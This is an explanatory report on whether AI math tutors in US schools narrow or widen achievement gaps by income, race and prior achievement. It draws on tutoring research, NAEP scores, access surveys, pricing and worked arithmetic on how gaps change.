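# AI math tutoring and inequality: which students gain and which are left behind

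## What AI math tutors do, and which students are at issue

An AI tutor is software that gives a student individual help based on what that student does. US schools have used such software in math for decades, mostly as practice programs that adjust the next problem to the student. Since 2023, companies have added tutors that converse with students using large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Supporters hope the software will give every child something close to the private tutor that wealthier families already pay for. Critics expect most of the benefit to go to students who have a good internet connection, an adult nearby and a firm grasp of earlier math, leaving their classmates further behind. The same product could have either effect, depending on who uses it and how.

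### After a wrong answer

Suppose a fifth grader adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5 instead of 5/6. The student has made the common mistake of adding the numerators and then the denominators.

An adaptive practice platform, such as Khan Academy's practice exercises or IXL, is software that chooses each student's next problem from earlier answers and gives prewritten feedback. If a student adding fractions answers 2/5 and the stored answer is different, the program marks it wrong. Depending on the product, it then offers another try, a hint, a video or a worked solution. It also lowers the student's score for adding fractions, often by knowledge tracing, which uses right and wrong answers to estimate the probability that a student has learned a skill. The next problem may be a similar sum or a step back to equivalent fractions. Some platforms store comments for the most common wrong answers, but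 a student who gives a less common one gets the general explanation, whatever reasoning led to the mistake.

Many of these platforms use mastery learning, in which a student moves to the next skill only after showing command of the current one, for instance by getting several problems right in a row. An ordinary class spends a set amount of time on each topic and students finish at different levels, whereas mastery learning requires the same level of everyone and lets the time vary. In theory, this suits students with gaps in earlier material, but those who start further behind need more hours to reach the same point, and someone has to make that time available.

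Students type their answers to a chat tutor, or sometimes speak or upload handwritten work, and a language model writes a reply on the spot. Khanmigo, from Khan Academy, and Goblins, a tutor for math classes, are chat tutors. Developers typically instruct the model to withhold the solution and guide the student toward it. If a student adds a fraction to 1/2 and gets 2/5, the tutor might ask how, and after the student explains, point out that 2/5 is smaller than 1/2. Developers don't have to anticipate the mistake and write a hint for it. But the student must put their confusion into words, and the model can make errors or give the answer away. General-purpose chatbots have no instructions to withhold solutions unless someone adds them, and *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a brief from the National Student Support Accelerator, a Stanford program on tutoring, notes that these chatbots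 often serve as "homework helpers or answer engines."

In hybrid tutoring, a human tutor and tutoring software work with the same student. The fifth grader might practice on a platform while a tutor watches a dashboard, notices three fraction errors in a row and starts a conversation. In another version, the AI writes the replies and a person checks them. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes a trial by Google and Eedi Labs in which a human tutor reviewed the answers that LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, gave to students. In a third version, the human does all the talking and the software suggests what to ask next.

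The National Student Support Accelerator ranks these arrangements by "relational intensity", the depth and consistency of the human connection, and finds weaker evidence for those with less human involvement. It rates the evidence for live tutors as robust and the effectiveness of AI with no human oversight as unknown. Chris Agnew, who directs Stanford's AI Hub for Education, told Education Week (2026) that people hear "AI tutor" and picture a young person alone with a chatbot, when the term covers a range of models, some with strong evidence and some with very little. It therefore means little to say that AI tutoring works without saying which kind.

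### Why schools want the software

Human tutoring is expensive, but it works unusually well. *Tutoring*, a research review by Loeb and Robinson, puts its average effect on achievement at between 0.29 and 0.37 standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how widely scores spread around their average; when scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of students fall within one SD of the average. Because every test has its own scale, researchers subtract the comparison group's average from the tutored group's average and divide by the SD. A 5-point advantage on a test with an SD of 50 is therefore an effect of 0.10 SD. That would move a median student to about the 54th percentile, while an effect of 0.30 SD would move the student to about the 62nd.

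The lower figure in Loeb and Robinson's range comes from a pooled analysis of 96 randomized trials. They also cite a review of programs for disadvantaged students that found an effect of 0.36 SD, and an evaluation of Saga Education, which gave Chicago high school students daily math tutoring in small groups. The tutoring raised the scores of those who took part by 0.18 to 0.40 SD.

Districts should expect smaller effects than this. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale*, pooled the trials again and looked separately at those most like the programs policymakers now want to run. Effects in those trials were a third to a half as large as in the full sample, and they fell steeply as programs grew. Loeb and Robinson attribute much of the decline to fewer sessions and larger groups.

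Tutoring is delivered less intensively mostly to save money. Human tutoring costs from about a thousand to several thousand dollars per student a year, and most of that pays people. The intensive form, called high-impact tutoring, means at least three sessions a week with no more than four students per tutor, so a full-time tutor who teaches five groups a day reaches at most twenty students. Software can serve another student for almost nothing. That is a large part of its appeal now that the federal pandemic money behind much of the recent growth in tutoring has run out. Loeb and Robinson warn that the changes most likely to cut costs, including heavier reliance on technology, are also the most likely to reduce effectiveness. If they are right, districts that buy software because they can't afford tutors are likely to get less effective tutoring.

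### Which students

*Low-income*, in US data, usually means that a student qualifies for free or reduced-price school meals. Students qualify for free meals if their family income is at most 130 percent of the federal poverty line, and for reduced-price meals if it is at most 185 percent. The measure is blunt because it puts a homeless child and the child of two low-wage workers in one category, and because many schools in poor areas now feed everyone free without collecting individual applications. In 2024 the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the federal agency that runs the national tests, replaced meal eligibility with "economically disadvantaged" in its *Performance by Student Group*. NCES has also begun publishing a broader index that combines a student's meal eligibility, the share of eligible students at the school, the number of books at home and the parents' education.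 According to its *About the NAEP Mathematics Assessment*, these four factors together explained more of the variation in scores than any one of them did alone.

*Minoritized* describes racial and ethnic groups that a society has put at a disadvantage, whatever their size. In US math research, the term usually covers Black, Hispanic and Native American students. It tends to exclude Asian American students because they have the highest average math scores of any group, although scores vary widely among Asian American communities.

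An *English learner* is a student whose English is not yet strong enough for ordinary classwork in English. Schools identify these students with a language test and remove them from the category once they pass. The group therefore keeps losing its most successful students, so its average score would stay low even if every student in it made good progress.

*Below grade level* describes a student's score, not their background, and there is no single agreed cutoff for it. National results use three levels, Basic, Proficient and Advanced, but NCES's *Explore Results for the 2024 NAEP Mathematics Assessment* cautions that Proficient does not mean grade level. Studies of tutoring software mostly use prior achievement instead, which is a student's score on a test taken before the study began.

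These groups overlap a great deal. According to The Hechinger Report's *A dismal report card in math and reading*, more than two-thirds of the lowest-scoring quarter of eighth graders in 2024 were economically disadvantaged, over 40 percent were Hispanic, a quarter were Black, and a quarter were English learners. In the top quarter, fewer than a quarter of students were economically disadvantaged and 5 percent were Black.

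In the same figures, however, a quarter of the lowest scorers were white, and close to a third were not low-income. Low-income students make up a little under half of the age group and somewhat more than two-thirds of the bottom quarter, so only about a third of low-income eighth graders are among the lowest scorers. A tutor that helps students who are behind will therefore reach many low-income students and miss many others, and a trial that reports gains for low scorers does not by itself show how gains differ by income or race.

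### The latest national scores

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests representative samples of US students and comes in two versions. The long-term trend test has asked similar questions of 9- and 13-year-olds since the 1970s, and the main test follows current curricula in grades 4, 8 and 12. Their scores are not comparable with each other. The most recent math results, which NCES released in June 2026, are from the 2025 long-term trend test. These averages, on a scale of 0 to 500, come from NCES's *Technical appendix tables for 2025 long-term trend reading and mathematics*:

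| Group | Age 9 | Age 13 |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 238 | 270 |
| Economically disadvantaged | 225 | 253 |
| Not economically disadvantaged | 249 | 284 |
| White | 246 | 282 |
| Black | 220 | 247 |
| Hispanic | 226 | 254 |
| English learners | 217 | 232 |
| Not English learners | 241 | 274 |

The income gap was 24 points at age 9 and 31 points at age 13. White students outscored Black students by 26 points at age 9 and 35 at age 13, and Hispanic students by 20 and 28. NCES's *Reading and Mathematics Scores Improve for 9-Year-Old Students* (2026) describes a student who scores 250 as having an initial understanding of the four operations and being able to solve one-step word problems. The average low-income 13-year-old scores barely above 250, in the years when classes are turning to algebra.

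Nine-year-olds gained 4 points between 2022 and 2025, and scores rose among the lowest performers too. But thirteen-year-olds made no significant progress after 2023 and remained 10 points below the 2020 average for their age. In 2012 the income gap in scores at age 13 was 27 points.

The main NAEP test, whose latest published results are from early 2024, gives a bleaker picture of the older students. The average for eighth graders did not change significantly from 2022, but NCES's *2024 Mathematics Grades 4 & 8* reports that scores rose at the 75th and 90th percentiles and fell at the 10th and 25th. Averages fell for economically disadvantaged students, Hispanic students, students with disabilities and English learners. The Hechinger Report calls the resulting gap between high and low scorers the largest in the test's history. The National Assessment Governing Board, which sets NAEP policy,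 expects to release the next main results in early 2027.

These NAEP scores do not show whether tutoring software has helped or hurt, because they change with attendance, teaching, family circumstances and much else. NCES's *About the NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment* states that NAEP is not a controlled experiment and cannot identify causes.

### How researchers measure a tutor's effect

Comparing students who use a tutor with students who don't is an unreliable way to find out whether it works, because students don't end up in the two groups by chance. Software companies can easily make this comparison, since their programs log every minute of use. But students who log in every week may be more motivated, or have a quiet room, or have a teacher who runs an orderly class, and such students would probably have scored higher than other students even without the software. Researchers call this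 selection bias. It can also make a useful tool look harmful, as when a teacher assigns the program only to students who are failing. Adjusting for earlier test scores removes some of the bias, but school records rarely show how motivated students are or whether they have a quiet room.

A randomized trial avoids this problem by offering the tutor to some students, classes or schools by chance and testing everyone at the end. Motivation and access to a quiet room are then spread about evenly across both groups, so a difference in average scores larger than luck would produce is due to the offer.

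A lottery can only offer students a program, though, and some will never open it. The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone offered a program, including those who hardly used it. If 25 of every 100 students use a tutor and gain 0.20 SD each, while the other 75 gain nothing, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.05 SD. A company will prefer to quote the 0.20, but a school board deciding whether to buy the product for a whole district should care more about the 0.05, because that is how much the district's average will rise. Loeb and Robinson point out that the gap between the two numbers was small in early studies of human tutoring, where nearly every student with a place attended, and is likely to be much larger for AI tutors and other programs that students can ignore.

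A trial needs more students to measure a difference between groups than to measure an average effect. To learn whether low-income students gained less than their classmates, researchers must estimate the effect for each group and compare the two. When the groups are the same size, the margin of error on that comparison is twice the margin on the overall effect, so a trial needs about four times as many students to estimate the difference as precisely. Many trials large enough to detect an average gain are therefore too small to show which students gained.

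Good trials of the newest tools are scarce. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, searched a Stanford collection of more than 800 papers as it stood in October 2025 and found 20 with strong causal evidence, none of them a high-quality study of students in US schools. Their search left out the older adaptive programs, which have a longer record of trials. They say causal research has largely not examined how AI affects educational equity.

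## What it means for a tutor to widen a gap

People who warn that AI tutors will widen the achievement gap may mean one of four things: some students don't have the tutor, some have it but use it less, some use it as much but learn less per hour, or the difference in average scores between two groups grows. Only the last is a wider gap. The others are possible causes, and any of them can be true while the gap stays the same or shrinks. For example, a group with less access can make up for it if the students who have the tutor use it for more hours.

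Public health researchers face the same problem, and call it intervention-generated inequality when a program works better for people who were already better off. *mHealth Technology Design and Evaluation for Early Childhood Health Promotion*, a review of mobile health programs, describes a model for identifying such inequality in access, uptake, adherence and effectiveness. Holstein and Doroudi (2021) note in *Equity and Artificial Intelligence in Education* that students of high socioeconomic status use free online courses disproportionately, even though the courses are open to anyone with an internet connection.

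### The arithmetic of a gap

Three numbers multiplied together give a group's average gain from a tutor:

**average gain = share with access × hours used × gain per hour**

Hours used is the average among students with access. Gain per hour should count only what students learn beyond what they would have learned in that hour without the tutor. The change in the gap is the average gain of the stronger group (the one that started with the higher average score) minus that of the weaker group. A positive result means the gap has widened.

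Suppose that a stronger and a weaker group of students all have accounts on a practice platform, and that students gain 0.0047 SD per hour of practice, a rate from research on adaptive practice platforms. Over a year, the stronger group practices for 12 hours and gains 0.056 SD, while the weaker group practices for 4 hours and gains 0.019 SD. Both groups have learned more than they would have without the software, but the gap between them has widened by about 0.038 SD.

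Now suppose the school sets aside half an hour a week for the weaker group, or 18 hours over a 36-week year. That group gains 0.085 SD and the stronger group still gains 0.056 SD, so the gap narrows by about 0.028 SD. Neither change is large, since a gap of 0.80 SD would grow to about 0.84 SD in the earlier case and shrink to about 0.77 SD in this one.

Eighteen hours is a realistic figure. In a Tennessee trial of Khanmigo, students who used it in existing remedial sessions practiced about 30 minutes a week more than the comparison group (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026, *One Click Away*). In India, supervised class time raised use of Khan Academy from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week, or from about 4 hours to about 24 over the trial's 31 weeks (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026, *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*).

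Gain per hour can also differ between groups, and Oreopoulos and Low cite evidence that weaker students gain less from each hour on a practice platform. If the weaker group learns at two-thirds of the stronger group's rate, it gains the same 0.056 SD from 18 hours that the stronger group gains from 12, and the gap stays the same. At half the rate, the gap widens, and the weaker group would need 24 hours to keep pace. Lack of access has the same effect. If both groups gain equally per hour but only two-thirds of the weaker group can log in, 18 hours each for those students again leaves the average gap unchanged.

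| Weaker group's practice | Weaker group's gain (SD) | Stronger group's gain, 12 hours (SD) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.019 | 0.056 | widens by 0.038 |
| 12 hours | 0.056 | 0.056 | unchanged |
| 18 hours | 0.085 | 0.056 | narrows by 0.028 |
| 18 hours at two-thirds of the rate | 0.056 | 0.056 | unchanged |
| 18 hours at half the rate | 0.042 | 0.056 | widens by 0.014 |

The rate also varies between settings. In the Indian trial, math scores rose by almost half an SD with about 21 extra hours of practice, more than four times the gain per hour assumed here. The program included supervision and coordination with teachers as well as software, so the formula is more useful for predicting whether a gap will widen or narrow than by how much.

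### Equal access, equal gain and a narrower gap

Every student in the table has an account except where noted, yet the gap widens in some cases, narrows in others and stays the same in the rest. So a district that aims for equal access has not yet decided what should happen to the gap. *Preparing Students for AI-Powered Materials Discovery* (Mei, Moore and Sayler, 2026) distinguishes access equity, which concerns devices, software and support, from impact equity, which requires comparable learning gains across groups. But comparable gains only preserve the existing gap. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (Kizilcec and Lee, 2020) defines equality as both groups benefiting from an innovation by the same amount, and equity as the group that is behind benefiting more.

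Other researchers define equity so that a program can achieve it while the gap grows. *Equity in College Physics Student Learning* (2018) includes a standard called equity of individuality, which a program meets if it improves outcomes for students from marginalized groups, whatever happens to everyone else. The weaker group's 4 hours of practice would meet this standard. The standard exists because constant comparison with higher-scoring groups can encourage people to see marginalized students as deficient. However, the paper acknowledges that the standard can hide a growing difference.

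Schools often pick software because it worked on average in trials. Joyce (2023), in *Prioritizing Improvement Among Disadvantaged Students in Principle and in Practice*, points out that a good average result is no reason to expect a narrower gap. If schools of every kind adopt a program and it raises scores by the same amount in all of them, the gap stays the same. If its effects vary, students with more background knowledge will often be better placed to benefit. Kizilcec and Lee report that most studies of educational technology have found widening gaps.

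Whether a gap has narrowed can depend on the measure. Suppose the share of students who reach a benchmark rises from 10 to 18 percent in one group and from 40 to 52 percent in another. The difference between the groups has grown from 30 to 34 points, but the ratio has fallen from 4 to about 3. For this reason, *Equity Impact Assessment of Interventions to Promote Physical Activity among Older Adults* recommends calculating both. Average test scores have no natural zero, so ratios of them mean little, and gap research mostly uses differences.

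### One program, several gaps

A tutor can narrow the gap between high and low scorers while widening the gap between better-off and low-income students. Suppose a school has 100 low-income students, 40 of them below grade level, and 100 better-off students, 15 of them below grade level. The school schedules 18 hours of practice for every student below grade level and leaves the rest to practice at home, where low-income students practice for 4 hours and better-off students for 12.

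Students below grade level get 18 hours of tutoring and the others average about 9. At a gain of 0.0047 SD per hour, this narrows the achievement gap by about 0.044 SD. But it widens the income gap by about 0.016 SD, because low-income students average 9.6 hours and better-off students 12.9. Low-income students average fewer hours because most of them are not behind and so get no scheduled time.

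A program that favors low-income students will tend to narrow racial gaps too, because Black and Hispanic students are more likely than white students to be low-income. But racial gaps may not narrow if students of different races with similar incomes have different access to the tutor, use it for different amounts of time or gain differently from it. In health research, *Unequal Gain of Equal Resources across Racial Groups* describes this last pattern, in which the same resources benefit some racial groups less than others.

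A group's average can improve even when the gains within the group are uneven. Joyce notes that KIPP, a network of charter schools that serves mostly low-income Black and Hispanic students, often works best for the most advantaged among them. An income gap can likewise narrow while the poorest students get little of the benefit.

### Why trials miss differences between groups

Comparing a tutor's effect on two groups usually takes more than four times as many students as measuring its average effect, because the difference between the groups tends to be smaller than the average effect and is also harder to measure.

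In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman explains why a difference between groups is harder to detect than an average effect. Suppose a trial offers a tutor to half of its N students and measures scores in SDs. The standard error, or typical size of the error due to chance, is 2/√N for the average effect and 4/√N for the difference in effect between two equal groups of students. A trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that is 2.8 standard errors from zero. If the trial is just large enough to have that chance of detecting the average effect, a difference between groups half as big is only 0.7 standard errors from zero, because its standard error is twice as large. The chance of detecting that difference is about 10 percent, and raising it to 80 percent would take 16 times as many students.

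The few trials that do detect such a difference also exaggerate it. Gelman calculates that the statistically significant estimates would average more than three times the true difference. A striking benefit or harm for one subgroup in a modest trial is therefore likely to be overstated.

Detecting a difference between two groups' gains can take many more students than detecting their average gain, and the ratio depends on how unequal the gains are. When the groups practice for 12 and 4 hours, the difference in their gains equals the average gain, 0.038 SD. In the simplest kind of trial, detecting the average would take about 22,000 students and detecting the difference about 89,000, four times as many. When the weaker group gets 18 hours instead of 4, the average gain rises to 0.071 SD but the difference falls to 0.028 SD. Showing that the software works would then take about 6,300 students,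 and showing that it narrows the gap would take about 158,000, or 25 times as many.

Researchers can cut these numbers substantially by adjusting for earlier test scores. Many trials randomly assign whole grades or schools, which raises the numbers, though by less when comparing students in the same schools. A trial that finds no significant difference by income has not shown that low-income students gained as much as higher-income students. The average effect in the example isn't unrealistically small. Oreopoulos and Low randomly assigned 53 grade-level groups in 18 middle schools and found gains of 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year.

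### Is a wider gap a harm if everyone gains?

In *The rhetoric and reality of gap closing* (2005), the psychologists Ceci and Papierno argue that many programs help disadvantaged children when offered only to them, and widen gaps when offered to everyone. They present this as a dilemma for national policy: how much to invest in the top students and how much in the bottom. Joyce argues, provisionally, for putting gaps first. The argument relies on the idea of a positional good, something whose value to its owner depends on how much of it other people have. Applied to a math tutor, it runs like this:

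1. Part of the value of a math score lies in its rank, because students compete for selective courses, college places and jobs.
2. Good places are limited, so they don't multiply just because everyone's scores go up.
3. If the stronger group gains more, the weaker group's chances of winning a place therefore fall, even though its members know more math.
4. Those chances matter a great deal, since better jobs bring more autonomy and respect as well as more money.
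5. The stronger group owes much of its lead to unfair circumstances and isn't entitled to a bigger one.

It follows that a widening gap does the weaker group an unjust harm, which the extra math may not make up for.

The usual reply is that withholding a useful tool helps nobody. An opinion piece in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, compares banning classroom AI for the sake of equity with San Francisco's decision to put all students in the same math courses through sophomore year. That policy, according to the piece, reduced inequality by "lowering the ceiling instead of raising the floor." Philosophers call this leveling down. In the example, a ban would lower the stronger group's scores by 0.056 SD and the weaker group's by 0.019 SD, so the gap would narrow without either group learning more math.

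Banning the tutor could help a few students in the weaker group if they are competing for a limited number of places, but it could hurt some if everyone above a fixed score gets in. Suppose the two groups are the same size and start 0.80 SD apart, every student gains their group's average, and an advanced program admits the top tenth of all students. Without the tutor, about 37 of every 1,000 students in the weaker group get in. After the stronger group practices for 12 hours and the weaker group for 4, about 35 do, so a ban would restore two places. Now suppose the program instead admits everyone who scores at least half an SD above the original overall average. The tutor then raises the number admitted from the weaker group from about 184 per 1,000 to about 189, and a ban would remove those five places.

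The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the number of good places is limited. Freiman (2014) argues in *Priority and Position* that over time it is not. In Freiman's example, a woman with a doctorate beats a woman with a master's degree to a research job, makes a breakthrough, and later hires her rival for a better position than the one they competed for. If other people's education creates jobs, holding it back could leave the less educated with fewer opportunities. Freiman grants that one invented case can't settle how often this happens, and that the answer depends on the time frame. A growing economy may add good jobs over a couple of decades, but that doesn't help a thirteen-year-old competing for a place in next year's algebra class.

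In *Educational Equality versus Educational Adequacy* (2009), the philosophers Brighouse and Swift, whose work on positional goods Freiman criticizes, rank equality below improving the lives of those with the worst prospects. They can therefore accept an unequal gain that helps the worst off, but they still regard the inequality as unfair and ask why the benefit couldn't come without it. In *Educational Justice, Epistemic Justice, and Leveling Down* (2013), Kotzee objects that weighing education's competitive benefits against its other benefits obscures what the other benefits alone would require.

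In the worked example, Brighouse and Swift's question has an answer. The school can schedule 18 hours for the weaker group, which then learns more math than under either a ban or unrestricted use, and about 39 of every 1,000 students get into the selective program. The stronger group keeps its 12 hours and everything it learns from them. This makes a ban hard to defend, but it also weakens the case for a district that buys accounts for everyone, leaves practice to families and defends the policy by pointing out that all groups gained.

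However, if the extra 14 hours per student replace math teaching that was just as effective, the weaker group gains nothing from them. If they take a teacher away from other students, those students may learn less. Education Next's *Why Achievement Gap Mania Isn't Cost-Free* cites Tennessee data in which high scorers made adequate progress only with the top fifth of teachers, while lower scorers progressed with all but the least effective.

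## Access: devices, paid versions and schools that adopt

To use an AI tutor, a student needs a device, an internet connection, an account and permission. Most US teenagers now have a device and a connection at home. The larger differences are in what their schools have bought and organized and in how much help a free account allows.

### Devices and connections at home

In fall 2024, 88 percent of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 had a desktop or laptop computer at home and 95 percent had a smartphone, according to Pew Research Center's *Teens and Internet, Device Access Fact Sheet* (2025). Teenagers from the poorest households were the least likely to have either.

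| Household income | Computer at home | Smartphone | Tablet | Online "almost constantly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | 78% | 89% | 64% | 51% |
| $30,000 to $74,999 | 81% | 94% | 64% | 50% |
| $75,000 or more | 93% | 96% | 73% | 43% |

Differences by race were smaller. Among Black teenagers, 85 percent had a computer at home, compared with 89 percent of both white and Hispanic teenagers. Black teenagers were the most likely of the three groups to have a smartphone or a tablet.

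The last column suggests that few low-income teenagers lack the internet altogether. But it measures how often they go online, which is a poor guide to the quality of their connection, since a teenager can be online all day on a phone with a limited data plan. It is also hard to write out several lines of algebra on a phone.

The difference in home computer access would matter most for a tutor that students can use only at home. If every teenager with a home computer practiced for 12 hours a year and gained 0.0047 SD per hour, as in the earlier example, the 15-point difference in access between the poorest and the best-off households would widen the achievement gap between them by less than 0.01 SD. The difference between 12 and 4 hours of practice would widen it by 0.038 SD.

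Low-income teenagers already use general-purpose chatbots for school, and more heavily than others. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 US teenagers for Pew in September and October 2025. Of these, 54 percent had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork and 43 percent to solve a math problem. About 60 percent of Black and Hispanic teenagers had used one for schoolwork, compared with 49 percent of white teenagers. One in five teenagers from households earning under $30,000 did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 7 percent from households earning $75,000 or more.

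A chatbot that gives students the answers does not teach them much. Adults could steer teenagers toward better uses, but parents in the poorest households were less likely to have talked with their teenager about chatbots (43 percent, compared with 56 percent in the best-off households).

### Which schools adopt, train teachers and write rules

Students who use an AI tutor in class rely on the school's computers and account, so their access depends less on family income and more on the school's decisions. In *AI Diffusion Gaps*, Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed 1,254 principals of public, charter and private schools between December 2025 and February 2026. Ninety percent said that teachers at their school were using generative AI by June 2025, up from about 20 percent two years earlier, but only 64 percent said their staff had received any AI training by then. Fifty-eight percent had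 no written AI policy, and 76 percent had no license or contract for an AI tutoring platform. Forty-eight percent of schools encouraged students to use AI within rules, while 46 percent discouraged it without banning it.

Campos and Singleton combined seven measures into an index of schools' "AI integration." One is whether the school has a license for an AI tutor. The others cover its written policy, its stance on student use, teachers' use, staff training, the principal's own use and the principal's expectations for the next three years. They measured disadvantage by the share of students eligible for free or reduced-price meals, by test scores and by neighborhood income. By all three measures of disadvantage, a school one standard deviation more disadvantaged scored 0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations lower on the index.

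That difference is modest. One SD in meal eligibility is about 27 percentage points, so a school where 80 percent of students qualify would score roughly 0.14 to 0.22 SD below a school where 26 percent do. The typical poorer school would rank at about the 41st to 44th percentile of the better-off schools.

The index is also a loose guide to who has a tutor, because only one of its seven parts concerns tutoring. Private schools scored 0.39 to 0.44 SD below traditional public schools, about four times the difference between schools one SD apart in disadvantage. Few people would conclude from this that private school students are being left behind. Campos and Singleton accept that some schools may have other priorities, and leave open whether lower integration leads to lower achievement.

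Fewer than 2 percent of the principals Campos and Singleton invited replied. To check whether those who replied differed from those who didn't, they randomly offered some principals a guaranteed payment, which raised the response rate by 35 to 47 percent. The gaps were about the same among principals who had needed more persuading. This is reassuring, although almost no one replied even when offered the largest payments.

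Adjusting for district size reduced the disadvantage gap among public schools by about a third, from 0.11 to 0.07 SD. A large district can write one policy and run one training program for dozens of schools, while in a small district the same job may fall to a superintendent with no technology staff. Schools integrated AI more when the principal believed that it improves learning or had an enthusiastic teacher on staff, but this explained almost none of the gap between richer and poorer schools. Persuading principals might therefore raise AI use everywhere without narrowing the gap.

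*AI Inequity Is Developing in Schools*, a Chicago Booth Review article about the survey, misleadingly reports that a third of schools spent federal pandemic money on AI. In the paper, only about 13 percent of principals said their school had done so, while 67 percent said it had not. The rest presumably didn't know.

Surveys of AI guidance and teacher training show a larger difference by poverty. In the 2023–24 school year, 13 percent of principals in the highest-poverty schools told RAND, a nonprofit research organization, that their school or district gave guidance on using AI, compared with 25 percent in the lowest-poverty schools. RAND surveyed about 300 districts in fall 2024, according to Education Week (2025). It found that 67 percent of low-poverty districts had trained teachers on AI, compared with 39 percent of high-poverty districts, K-12 Dive reports. Across all districts, the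 share had risen from 23 to 48 percent in a year.

*AI Early Adopters*, a presentation by the Center on Reinventing Public Education (Dusseault, Haderlein and colleagues, 2026), gives the latest figures in circulation, 87 percent of high-income districts and 62 percent of low-income ones. These figures probably reflect plans, because the slides cite RAND's 2025 report, which based its projections for fall 2025 on what districts said they planned to do. If every district followed through, the gap narrowed only from 28 points to 25.

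Training affects access because a teacher who has never seen an AI tutor is unlikely to assign it. Low use may in turn reduce training. Julia Kaufman, a RAND researcher, told Education Week that teachers and principals in high-poverty schools use AI less, so their districts probably see less need for guidance.

Written policies have spread slowly. In December 2024, 31 percent of public schools had a policy on students' use of AI and 30 percent had no plans to write one, according to federal School Pulse Panel data cited by Child Trends. In spring 2025, 45 percent of principals reported that their school or district had a policy on AI, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise but is guidance keeping pace* (2026). The share was no higher in Campos and Singleton's later survey, but that survey included private schools and asked a somewhat different question, so the three figures don't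 form a trend.

Teachers describe even less direction than principals do. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Ash and Senseman, 2026) reports that 18 percent of the 2,069 public school teachers Gallup surveyed in February and March 2026 had received any formal guidance on AI. Sixty-nine percent had received no guidance of any kind on using it for one-on-one instruction or tutoring. Teachers in higher-income schools were somewhat more likely to have guidance, mostly informal.

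Most of this evidence comes from private surveys because the federal ones have shrunk. The American Statistical Association reports that most NCES studies involving school staff stalled or ended in early 2025.

### What a paid version buys

Goblins, the chat tutor for math classes, has a free plan that gives each student live help on up to 15 problems a month, according to Goblins' *Best AI math tutor for schools (2026)* (2026). The plan also includes worksheet uploads and assignments that match state standards, and a teacher can start without a credit card. The paid plan, Goblins Max, removes the limit on live help and gives a school or district reports on students' progress and engagement. The company negotiates the price with each school or district.

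Over a nine-month school year, the free plan covers 135 problems. If a problem with help takes four minutes, that comes to 9 hours, half of the 18 that the weaker group practiced in the worked example. The limit is the same for every student but affects some more than others. A student who has mastered fractions may need help with a few problems a month, while a classmate two grades behind could use up the month's allowance in an afternoon. Few students with access to a chat tutor use it enough to reach the limit, but it restricts those who would have to use it heavily to catch up.

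Other companies' pricing favors different schools. Khanmigo costs districts from $10 per student a year, according to Goblins. Skye, a voice tutor from the British company Third Space Learning, starts at $5,000 per school for unlimited sessions, which is $10 per student in a school of 500 and $50 in a school of 100. Flexi, from the nonprofit CK-12 Foundation, is free, although the foundation warns that Flexi's answers are not always right. These comparisons come from the marketing of Goblins, a competitor, so schools should confirm the prices.

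Paying can also buy a better model. Xu (2026), in *FairTutor*, an independent researcher in Shanghai, tried to measure how much better. Xu's measure is the average quality of a premium tutor's answers minus the average quality of a cheaper tutor's answers to the same questions. Quality is a score from 1 to 5 that combines seven ratings:

**quality = 0.30 correctness + 0.20 clarity + 0.20 scaffolding + 0.10 fit to the student's grade + 0.10 not giving the answer away + 0.05 empathy + 0.05 safety**

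Scaffolding means support that lets a student take the next step, such as a hint or a simpler version of the problem. The premium model was OpenAI's GPT-5, and the cheap one was Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

FairTutor is software designed to give answers of nearly premium quality at a lower price. A cheap model plans and drafts a reply, then scores its own draft. If the score is at least 4.0, or 4.2 for a hard question, and no critical rating is too low, the student gets the draft. If the draft falls a little short, the cheap model rewrites it. The software sends the question to GPT-5 if the draft is wrong or unsafe, or if the rewrite isn't good enough. In the test, GPT-5 answered 18 percent of the questions.

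| Tutor | Overall quality | Scaffolding | Share of premium quality | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 for every question | 4.87 | 4.64 | 100% | 100% |
| FairTutor | 4.76 | 4.38 | 97.1% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-8B for every question | 4.40 | 3.64 | 88% | 0.8% |

Since the lowest possible score is 1, Xu subtracts 1 from each score before calculating the share of premium quality. FairTutor reached 97.1 percent and cut the cost by 71.6 percent. But the cheap model alone reached 88 percent for less than a hundredth of the premium price, so FairTutor closes three-quarters of the quality gap at about 35 times the cheap model's cost. The cheap model was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 but scored a full point lower on scaffolding, which means helping a student work the problem out. A family that judges a tutor by whether its answers are right might not notice this weakness.

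GPT-5 graded all the answers, including its own. Xu then had another model, DeepSeek-V4, grade them again. The two sets of grades correlated only moderately (0.53) but ranked the tutors in the same order. The 50 questions were computer-generated, covered five subjects including math, and allowed one reply each. No student or teacher took part. Xu estimated the costs by assuming that GPT-5 is 75 to 100 times as expensive as the cheap model, and did not include the cost of grading. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a premium model gives better hints than of how much a student would lose without one.

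### Whether price will divide students

Xu worries that students who can pay will get better tutoring than students who can't, but the low price of school licenses makes this less likely. A license can cost about $15 per student a year, the price of a chat tutor in a recent trial with struggling students. A year of human tutoring costs at least about $1,000, enough to license the software for some 66 students. At $15 per student, a district can give every student the same version, whatever their family earns.

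A lack of money does not seem to be holding back high-poverty schools. After Campos and Singleton accounted for district size, spending per student explained little more of the gap. Schools with at least $5,000 available for AI scored higher on the index, but adjusting for budgets barely changed the gap between richer and poorer schools.

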